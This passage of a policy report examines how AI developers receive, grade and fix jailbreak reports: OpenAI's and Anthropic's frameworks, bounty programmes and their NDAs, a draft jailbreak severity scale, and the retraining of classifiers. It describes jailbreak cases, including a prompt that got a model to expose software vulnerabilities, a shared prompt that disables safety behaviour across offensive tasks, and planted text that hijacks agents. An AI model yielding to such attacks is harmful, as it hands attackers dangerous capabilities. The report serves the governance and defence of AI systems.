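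OpenAI firmly promises, "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" that sufficiently minimise the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI takes feedback from outside experts and the US government and its partners when it assesses risks, but only "where appropriate".

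Under this wording, the main test comes at release. A critic could argue that the condition must continue to hold afterwards, because a safeguard that anyone can bypass no longer minimises risk. OpenAI could reply that it promised to have effective safeguards before deployment and had them. Both sides would agree that the bypass is a problem, but meeting the condition at release does not settle how soon OpenAI must fix it.

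If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also controls when the halt ends.

The company had to apply the clause in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model, Astra, after testing it. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, but continued other development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and announced stronger safeguards for release. The clause took effect quickly because OpenAI treated doubt as sufficient reason to apply it. OpenAI has made no similar promise to treat a possible safeguard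 failure as real until it has shown otherwise.

Astra also prompted OpenAI to revise the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the document to combine safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already under way, now that models were reaching thresholds largely conceived in 2023. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", which may mean the rewrite or a separate document about training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains the company's practices from training to deployment and includes a section on incidents. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness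 Framework by early December, which leaves the April 2025 version in force.

One rule in the August announcement answers nearly all of the five questions by specifying a trigger, an action, a deadline and who decides. If OpenAI's monitoring finds that a model in training or testing has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers what a model does inside the company, so it doesn't help an outsider who has found a jailbreak, but it does show that a developer can write a precise rule for an unpredictable system.

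### OpenAI's rules on incidents

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its threshold for harm is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It also has three tiers for cyber capability, and the upper two closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds.

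Section 2.6 describes how OpenAI responds to potential AI safety incidents. Staff may learn of one from automated monitoring, employees, users' support tickets, or "notification from regulators or the press". They assess whether the event counts as an incident and how severe it is. Response teams then investigate its cause, scope and impact and, "if necessary", act to contain it. After the investigation, OpenAI "takes steps to implement longer-term solutions to address root causes".

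Of the current Anthropic and OpenAI texts discussed here, this one comes closest to a general duty to fix. It has a trigger, it calls for repair as well as disclosure, and a regulator's notice can start a case. But the trigger depends on definitions in a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which OpenAI summarises without reproducing the definitions. A single bypass that nobody has yet used for harm might or might not count as an incident under that plan. OpenAI says that even confirmed incidents are "remediated as appropriate". The section sets no deadline for repairs and mentions only the legal deadlines for reports to the authorities.

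Under this section, a regulator or a newspaper can alert OpenAI to a problem, and the same internal teams grade it in the same way. OpenAI does not commit to giving a government's assessment of severity extra weight, explaining a decision to do nothing, or letting the person who reported the problem check the repair. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, which may help employees more than outsiders.

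Two other passages could strengthen the case for a fix. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. For models subject to EU law, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for its judgement has been "materially undermined", for example by a serious incident, it will reassess the risks and update its published report as appropriate. A well-documented universal jailbreak could meet this test, so the reporter would do best to show which part of OpenAI's safety argument the jailbreak defeats.

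It is less clear what OpenAI must do after a bad result. OpenAI writes that if the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed unless" it adds sufficient safeguards. This could apply only to the decision to release a model, but the surrounding text supports a broader reading, because OpenAI names monitoring after deployment as one way to discover that a model needs more protection. In that case, OpenAI would have to repair the safeguard or stop offering the model, though it would still decide for itself how much risk was too much.

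The three current texts give these answers:

| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a capability threshold | A model reaches High or Critical | A "potential AI safety incident" |
| Promised action | "Maintain or improve" existing protections; report noteworthy changes | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Incidents "remediated as appropriate" |
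| Deadline | None for a fix; a Risk Report every three to six months | Before deployment, or during development for a Critical model | None for a fix; legal deadlines for reports to authorities |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's response teams |
| Standing of an outside request | None; outsiders review and comment | Government and expert feedback on risk, "where appropriate" | A regulator's notice can start an assessment |
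| Cyber misuse | No threshold | Two thresholds | Three tiers |

### Pauses, governments and rivals

A developer that cannot fix a jailbreak quickly might take the model offline in the meantime. The usual halting clause, as METR describes it, covers only a model whose capabilities have advanced faster than its protections. A jailbreak is different because the protections were in place at release and failed later.

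In an appendix to version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic firmly promises to delay development and deployment in two cases, both limited to models past the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will wait until it contains the risk as well as they do. Outside those cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. In a note accompanying version 3.1, the company stressed that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. That freedom is useful to a careful company, but it gives outsiders no basis for demanding a pause. Neither this policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a condition under which the developer must withdraw a model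 already on general release.

The promises to inform governments are also narrow. Anthropic commits in its policy to share recommendations with policymakers about the most worrying routes to new biological and chemical weapons, but not to tell officials about a jailbreak. On 30 June it agreed to notify them of significant jailbreaks, but version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect the following week, does not include that commitment. OpenAI's incident procedure has staff check whether the law requires a report to the authorities and whether other outreach is advisable, including under voluntary commitments. A government that wants to hear about jailbreaks from either company has to rely mainly on something outside the company's framework.

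Both companies also allow themselves to accept more risk in response to what rivals do. OpenAI set out its conditions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version, and the news story *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes them. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

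Anthropic's rule concerns what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little to dangers that other AI systems already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to raise public awareness of the risk. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a release to do so.

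These provisions are relevant to jailbreaks. In June, Amodei and his colleagues told officials by phone, within hours, that other models could do what the Amazon prompt had made Fable 5 do. This is a marginal risk argument. If the company had used it in a Risk Report to justify releasing a model, it would have needed approval from two separate bodies and a written comparison with competitors. No such procedure applies when the company uses the same argument to resist a request for a fix. The argument may well be correct, but it's also the easiest one for a developer to make, and it becomes more persuasive as the industry's weakest safeguards get weaker.

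### Whether a revisable promise is a commitment

The companies that wrote the texts discussed here can change them. Anthropic said version 3 of its policy drew on more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and its main reason for the rewrite was competition. Earlier versions committed it to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while its rivals carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might end up less safe. It concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

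Another reason is that nobody can yet specify which tests will reveal a danger in future models or which measures will contain it, so Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Its first year under the policy gives some support for this view. In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It said the delay had improved their quality, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Examples like this rarely settle the argument because they fit both sides' accounts. A supporter would see a company correcting a rule that had encouraged hurried work, while a critic would see one that missed a deadline and then doubled the interval.

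Zhu's comparison of successive frameworks is better evidence for the critics. If companies revised their policies only because they had learned more, one might expect them to strengthen promises about as often as they weakened them, but most of the changes Zhu counted went against the commitment. The count overstates the loss because some of these changes only moved a promise to another document, which need not weaken it. Moving a promise does, however, make it harder to find and to hold a company to.

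AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a different objection to OpenAI's revisions. It calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. On this view, the problem is the promise's content, and forbidding OpenAI to change it would only have kept a worse version in place. The rewrite announced in August 2026 also came with stricter monitoring and security, so revision can tighten a company's practice as well as loosen it.

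Anthropic's argument about competition applies most strongly to stopping the training of a new model, because a company that pauses could lose its place at the frontier and, with it, any influence over how others behave. Fixing a jailbreak is much less disruptive, because the model can usually stay on sale while the developer retrains a classifier. A rival's poor safeguards don't make the fix harder, though they can make it less worthwhile if attackers move to the rival's model. The case for version 3 therefore does little to justify dropping rapid remediation along with the larger commitments.

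Customers can rely on a shop's returns policy even though it may change, because they normally keep the terms displayed when they made their purchase. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes a similar commitment to keep a model under the terms that applied at its release, or to handle a report under the terms in force when it arrived. Fable 5 was released under version 3.3 and was under version 3.4 a month later.

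Both companies place some limits on how they change their frameworks. Anthropic's board must approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the text and its changelog by the day it takes effect. OpenAI presents material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework to two boards or board committees "for oversight", and publishes its explanation within 30 days of the change. Anthropic's rule is better for someone waiting for a repair, because the company cannot weaken the relevant promise and explain the change weeks later. Anyone reporting a jailbreak should save a copy of the framework that day and quote the clause they rely on.

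## Receiving a report and grading its severity

Anthropic's framework has no route for outsiders to report a jailbreak, and OpenAI's incident procedure mentions only general ones, such as support tickets. Both companies run separate programmes for outside reports, with rules that depend on the kind of harm a jailbreak enables. Someone who gets Claude Fable 5 to write attack code can report it without signing anything and publish it later. Someone who wants a reward for a jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons has to be accepted into a closed programme and agree to keep the finding secret.

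### Reporting channels

Anthropic opened its cyber jailbreak programme when it restored Fable 5 at the start of July 2026. The programme runs on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as markedly more transparent than usual. Anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other affected developers, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The company does not pay for these reports, and the programme covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its key submission channels around the clock, which makes a fast response possible but does not commit the company to reply or to fix anything.

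Reports of biological jailbreaks go through closed bounties. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, successful applicants get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the company's current classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers, and sets the amount using an internal rubric and its own discretion. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme, even after the company has fixed it.

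OpenAI runs a similar bounty. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for its GPT-5.5 model into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Accepted applicants must sign an NDA. The temporary bounty, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required a single prompt that could get answers to five biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Its NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message, and only the first person to succeed could receive the full reward.

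OpenAI (2026) had also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, but it excludes jailbreaks. It accepts, for example, reports of attacks that use planted text to hijack a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. Someone could try to submit a jailbreak under that exception, but the wording fits a software bug much better.

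In January 2026, anyone could use Anthropic's public form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, to submit a universal jailbreak that elicited information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons directly to a developer. Anthropic also accepts jailbreaks by email, although its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) and its May 2026 bug bounty policy give different addresses.

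In both policies, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, evaluate it promptly and not take legal action over good-faith research. But both policies cover conventional security flaws and exclude jailbreaks, so these promises may not apply to someone who emails a jailbreak. The critics' complaint is therefore partly right, because a researcher can reach Anthropic about a jailbreak but can't be sure of an answer.

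Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty programme because they take long-term work to fix. That explains at most why it might not promise a quick fix. A company that needs years to solve the general problem still benefits from knowing which attacks work today. Google instead relies on forms inside its products. Users can label an answer offensive or unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement. They can also report content as unlawful in their country, though Google warns that this form "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Neither form lets users describe the jailbreak.

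Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper reported a chemical weapons jailbreak to that address and received only an automated reply.

Organisations that test models by arrangement can reach the right staff. Barton-Cooper and Gleave of FAR.AI say that they have had to contact people on the relevant teams personally to get attention for their findings, which most researchers cannot do. Still, these contacts have not guaranteed FAR.AI a fix.

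| Channel | Who may use it | Secrecy | What the developer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | No NDA; researcher and company agree when to publish | Round-the-clock monitoring of key channels |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Successful applicants | NDA, which still applies after a fix | Up to $35,000, at its discretion |
| Anthropic's public biology form | Anyone | None stated | Nothing stated |
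| OpenAI's biology bounty | Successful applicants | NDA | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Google's in-product forms | Any user | None stated | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | None stated | Nothing stated |
| Testing by arrangement | Organisations the developer chooses | Depends on the agreement | No guarantee of action, in FAR.AI's experience |

Reporting a flaw through one of these channels does not entitle the reporter to a fix. The most generous channels offer money or freedom to publish. Freedom to publish may be more useful to a reporter who wants the flaw fixed, because a developer that knows the details will eventually become public has a reason to fix it first.

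### The cost of secrecy

An NDA is meant to stop researchers from publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, since anyone could then use it. The bounty NDAs last indefinitely, whereas security researchers traditionally used an embargo of a few months, during which the company repaired the flaw and the researcher could still warn others it affected.

A developer could fairly argue for withholding the prompt behind a fixed jailbreak, because attackers could use it as a starting point for new variants. This risk is a weak reason for concealing that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly propose that the NDA cover full prompts and harmful answers but let the researcher describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

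The secrecy terms also limit who can put pressure on the developer. A bounty participant who thinks Anthropic is taking too long cannot show the jailbreak to a government without the company's consent. Amazon's chief executive could tell the Treasury secretary about his researchers' finding, but a participant with an equally serious biological jailbreak would risk breaking a contract by doing the same. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to include exceptions for government bodies and for other developers whose models have the same weakness. Until NDAs include these exceptions, a researcher who might want to involve a government should think carefully before joining a bounty.

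Anthropic's rules on whether researchers may report flaws to other developers are inconsistent. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws in other companies' services. But the published terms of its biology bounty contain no exception for such reports, so a participant whose jailbreak also works on a rival's model apparently has to ask permission before warning the rival, even though warnings about these jailbreaks would protect the most people.

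Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly because of outside pressure, not because the risk is different. After the export controls, the company badly needed to show that it could handle reports about Fable 5. The timing supports them, but the subject matter also differs. Defenders can use a published software flaw to repair their systems, while published instructions for a pathogen help them much less. This would justify stricter handling of the answers a biological jailbreak produces, but not permanent silence about whether the jailbreak exists.

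Some skilled testers may refuse to take part if they have to sign an NDA. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave found similar objections to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on the forum Hacker News, though a few comments are weak evidence that many researchers are staying away. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

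Fear of lawsuits could also discourage a company from answering a report. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that if a developer documents its models' risks, people who later sue it may use the record to prove negligence, and an acknowledged jailbreak report is such a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this may partly explain the lack of response they have met. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though OpenAI later walked back its support. The testimony shows that OpenAI was interested in limiting its liability, but not that any company has ignored a report for this reason.

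### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent body eventually receive and grade reports. They base this proposal on CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has accepted reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. CERT/CC coordinates fixes among the affected companies and publishes advisories once the fixes are out, and no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

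Under the proposal, a researcher who passed an identity check could submit jailbreaks year-round. The clearing house would grade each one against a common rubric, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers were really dangerous. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that left reasonable time for a fix. When the embargo ended, the researcher could publish the work and receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

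Simultaneous notice might have helped in June. Anthropic and the officials learned of the Amazon jailbreak separately and then argued about its severity by phone. With a clearing house, they would have started from the same written finding and an independent severity grade. The government could still have imposed export controls that day, but if the grade was low, it would have had to dispute or disregard it.

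The beginnings of such a system exist. In July 2026, academics at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that passes reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC for coordination. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has brokered an agreement among its members to share information about such flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use the agreement.

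Some features of software disclosure would be hard to copy for jailbreaks. CERT/CC can publish an advisory after a fix because users who install the update are usually safe from that flaw, but a retrained classifier may still miss a reworded version of the same jailbreak. A collection of working universal jailbreaks would also attract thieves. An independent clearing house would therefore probably need to withhold some prompts for longer than CERT/CC withholds software flaws, and would face some of the same complaints about secrecy as the companies.

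### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Whoever receives a report needs to decide how serious it is. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic does not appear to have published a later version by early December.

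A grader works through the scale as follows:

1. Score the capability gain, which is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for a jailbreak that produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If the score is zero, stop and record the finding as CJS-0.
2. Score the breadth, which is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
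3. Score the ease of weaponization, assuming the attacker already knows the technique. A jailbreak that works at the first or second attempt scores higher than one that takes skilled prompting and many retries.
4. Score the discoverability, which is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.
5. Add the four scores, and convert the total into a provisional level from 0 to 4.
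6. Decide whether the calculation understates the danger. Judgement may raise the level but may not lower it.

The first axis, capability gain, concerns skill in cyberattacks. If a jailbroken model produces fifty supposed vulnerabilities, of which only three are real, and only an expert can tell which, the gain is smaller because the attacker still needs that expertise. The third axis, ease of weaponization, concerns skill in handling language models. A jailbreak could give a cyber expert enormous help and still score low on this axis if few people could get it to work.

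Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the severity, as on the scales used for earthquakes. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests something of this kind. If each point meant ten times as much, for example, a jailbreak that scored one point higher on both capability gain and breadth would be a hundred times worse. The stop rule also fits this reading, because if a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the product is zero however many targets it works on.

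The last step covers dangers that the four axes may miss. Anthropic gives three examples: an output that is alarming in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a jailbreak that will take a long time to block; and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed findings. This step can only raise the severity level, so a developer can't calculate a high level and then argue it down. The rule gives less protection against a developer that chooses low scores from the start or scores the capability gain at zero. The draft leaves unclear whether judgement can raise a finding's level after the grader has stopped at zero.

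Keeping a technique secret can also lower its severity grade. A technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. A researcher who reports a finding privately may therefore get a lower grade for it than if they had posted it online. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, since fewer attackers know about a confidential technique. But if the grade decides which fixes come first, researchers who report privately could wait longer for a fix than those who publish. The grade could also suddenly become too low if someone leaked the technique or another person found it.

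### Two worked examples

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In two hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021, when the flaw became public, and the model finds it. No other tool or model can find it, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. In a third case, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. The model does essentially the same thing as in the first two cases, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0.

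*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two more of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection (a common attack on databases) taken from ordinary tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The scores below apply the same method to the Amazon jailbreak. They are illustrative and unofficial, based on what each side said in public.

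| Axis | On Anthropic's facts | On the government's view |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because less capable models could produce the same results | High, because the prompt unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above zero, since the technique exposed several vulnerabilities; high if it works on most code |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Fairly high, since the request was simple, though the researchers needed several manual steps afterwards |
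| Discoverability | Not scored | High, since a programmer could easily ask a model to fix some code |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The two columns describe the same prompt. Anthropic could accept every score in the last three rows of the government's column except the level, and on its own account of the facts the grade would still be CJS-0, because a grader who gives zero for capability gain doesn't score the other axes. The dispute is therefore about what an attacker could already do with other tools.

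Discoverability could also be scored high or low. Anthropic gives the top score to a technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public", and asking a model to fix code seems to fit that description. But Amazon was a trusted reporter, and if it was keeping the technique confidential, the score could be zero. On the government's view of the finding, this choice might change the severity level, but it would still be well above CJS-0.

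A third person grading the jailbreak might take a position between the two. Suppose they accept Anthropic's comparison with other models but think Fable 5 produced fewer false alarms, and so give one point for capability gain instead of zero. They must then add the other three scores, some of which may be high, and the total could put the jailbreak in the middle of the scale. No other one-point change could affect the result as much as this step from no gain to a small one, and the dispute in June was close to that step.

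The columns also reflect different ideas about what the grader should measure. Anthropic compared the outputs in Amazon's report with what other models could produce. An official worried about national security would probably care more about what the same prompt could make Fable 5 do on harder code, where the model's abilities exceeded those of its rivals. Anthropic defines severity by the capabilities a jailbreak "unblocks", and that definition fits the official's measure at least as well as Anthropic's. To apply the official's measure, someone would have to run the technique on harder code and compare the results with other models'.

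### A baseline that moves

A jailbreak graded against today's tools becomes less severe as rival models improve, even if nobody fixes it. Anthropic accepts this, and its Log4Shell example depends on it. The argument for a moving baseline is that a grade should help people decide where to spend effort. If attackers can get the same help from several other models, blocking it in Fable 5 protects almost nobody. Blocking it also hinders programmers who use Fable 5 for ordinary repairs, as the new classifier did after June.

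Anthropic applies the same reasoning when deciding what to block. Its classifiers are supposed to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. If several rival models can find a certain type, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix that type too. Progress by other developers can therefore lower the severity of a jailbreak and narrow what Anthropic thinks its safeguards need to cover.

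This reasoning becomes circular if several developers use it at once. Suppose two companies sell homework tutors, and the same trick makes both tutors give finished answers. Each company can point out that pupils could already get the answers from the other's tutor, so both score the capability gain at zero and neither fixes the flaw, although pupils would have nowhere to get the answers if both tutors were fixed. Graders could avoid this by excluding from the baseline anything another model does only when jailbroken. Anthropic's draft refers to "comparable publicly deployed resources" and does not settle whether a jailbroken rival counts as one.

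0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10 that 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme, uses to rank jailbreaks. The formula is 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD). The first two terms appear to measure how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects, the third how well it transfers to different subjects, and the fourth how dangerous the outputs are. No term covers what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak. A jailbreak that worked on every company's model would gain up to four points for doing so, whereas Anthropic's scale might score it zero if the baseline included what attackers could get from other companies' jailbroken models.

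Graders could instead use a fixed date as the baseline, as OpenAI did when it measured a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. A developer then cannot lower a grade by pointing to a rival's new model. But a fixed baseline soon becomes too easy to beat. By 2026, ordinary coding assistants could do many things that no 2021 tool could, so many trivial jailbreaks would show a large gain and the scale would not help developers decide which to fix first.

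A moving baseline is therefore better for setting priorities, but a grade based on one needs a date and a list of the tools compared. Anthropic published both for the Amazon jailbreak when it named the eight models it had tested. It would also help to say whether those models performed the tasks with their own safeguards working. If the developer of a baseline model later blocks the behaviour, an old score of zero would no longer be justified.

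### Who assigns the grade

At present, the company that would have to fix a jailbreak usually decides how severe it is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this leads developers to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. Companies also use different rubrics, so one developer may put a finding in its top class while another pays it little attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't measure how often companies grade too low, and outsiders could hardly do so because NDAs keep most rubrics and findings secret.

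Even with a published scale, the developer has a lot of room for judgement. It chooses which tools to include in the baseline, runs the comparison and decides whether a small advantage counts as zero. In June, Anthropic did all this for a jailbreak in its most important product. A developer that wanted to avoid a fix could reach the same conclusion as an honest one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft and want other developers to join in and extend it to other catastrophic risks. A public rubric improves on the hidden ones in the biology bounties because a researcher who disagrees with a grade can say which axis the developer got wrong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would add an appeal to an independent expert. A developer would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert and would have to include the decision in published statistics, which would make repeated low grading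 visible. None of this requires a clearing house, so a developer could introduce it now.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that an independent standards body should own the scale. The paper proposes moving it to the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project of the security organisation OWASP that had reached version 0.8. The writer is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success. Other founding members include staff from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the US National Security Agency and the standards agency NIST. Developers would therefore still be involved if the scale moved to OWASP, but they would have to agree changes with people who do not sell models.

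Resilient Cyber also objects that the four axes leave out how people use the model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic cannot know every customer's setup, so it can only grade the jailbreak in general, and each customer would have to adjust the grade. The newsletter doubts that most will, because few organisations adjusted their scores in the same way under CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity scale for software vulnerabilities.

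CVSS gives another reason not to rely on severity alone. For years US federal agencies used it to set repair deadlines, although the score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has now replaced those deadlines with a decision method called SSVC. Anthropic's four axes also do not measure whether anyone is using a jailbreak, although its example of the most severe class includes active use against power grids or banks. A grader who followed the draft closely could therefore give the same score to a jailbreak that criminals were using every day and one that nobody had yet tried.

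## Fixing a jailbreak and checking the fix

Once a developer has graded a jailbreak and decided to act, it has to change the safeguards and check whether the change worked. Retraining the classifier can take less than an hour, but testing the new version, releasing it and having someone else try to break it usually take much longer.

### The repair in order

Staff first reproduce the jailbreak by running the reported prompts on the model as customers use it, with every safeguard switched on. They repeat the prompts because the model's answers vary. They also need to find out which safeguard failed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes UK AISI reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that included ways to get harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded by changing the product's configuration, since retraining a classifier would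 probably not have closed those gaps.

The reporter and the developer may disagree at this stage about whether the jailbreak is real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its release, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. A prompt can get past a classifier and still produce a vague or useless answer, so staff should compare the output with the same model's output when its safeguards are off.

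If a full fix will take days, the developer can apply a stopgap, such as tightening the model's standing instructions, setting the existing classifier to block at a lower level of suspicion, restricting accounts that use the technique, or sending a whole category of requests to a weaker model. These measures are all crude, and most inconvenience many legitimate users. The most drastic stopgap is to take the model offline.

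Next, the developer gathers more examples, because a classifier trained on one reported prompt may learn only its wording. Staff search the logs for similar attempts and ask a language model to write variations. *Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples* (Peng et al., 2024) describes this method, which Anthropic calls jailbreak proliferation. In the homework tutor example, a pupil got a finished answer by asking the tutor to proofread an incomplete solution. Variations might use a half-finished geometry proof or a friend's worksheet with the last step torn off. The training set also needs harmless requests that look similar, such as a request to proofread a finished essay.

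The developer retrains the classifier on both sets and measures how often it misses attacks and how often it blocks legitimate requests. If both rates are acceptable, the developer deploys the new classifier. The person who reported the jailbreak, or a government tester, should then try to jailbreak the model again, and the developer should keep monitoring use for new versions of the attack.

### How well retraining works

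The most detailed published figures on this process come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The company took about 16,000 prompts from an exercise in which invited testers attacked an early classifier, and split them into an earlier and a later half. It then trained a new classifier on generated variations of the earlier attacks and tested it on the later ones. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

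Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create the new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, though putting it into production could add days. The company estimated that it could often resolve a vulnerability within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. An attack that revealed a fundamental weakness might need a new kind of defence, which would take weeks to months.

Dividing the prompts by date made sense because a fix also has to stop later attacks. But the testers wrote the later prompts before the new classifier existed, so they couldn't design them to evade it. The 0.53% therefore measures how well the method handles more attacks of a similar kind, and a determined attacker who studied the new classifier would probably do better. Anthropic expected some attacks to circumvent these measures entirely.

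The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless text. It wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9% before retraining. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse this by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data.

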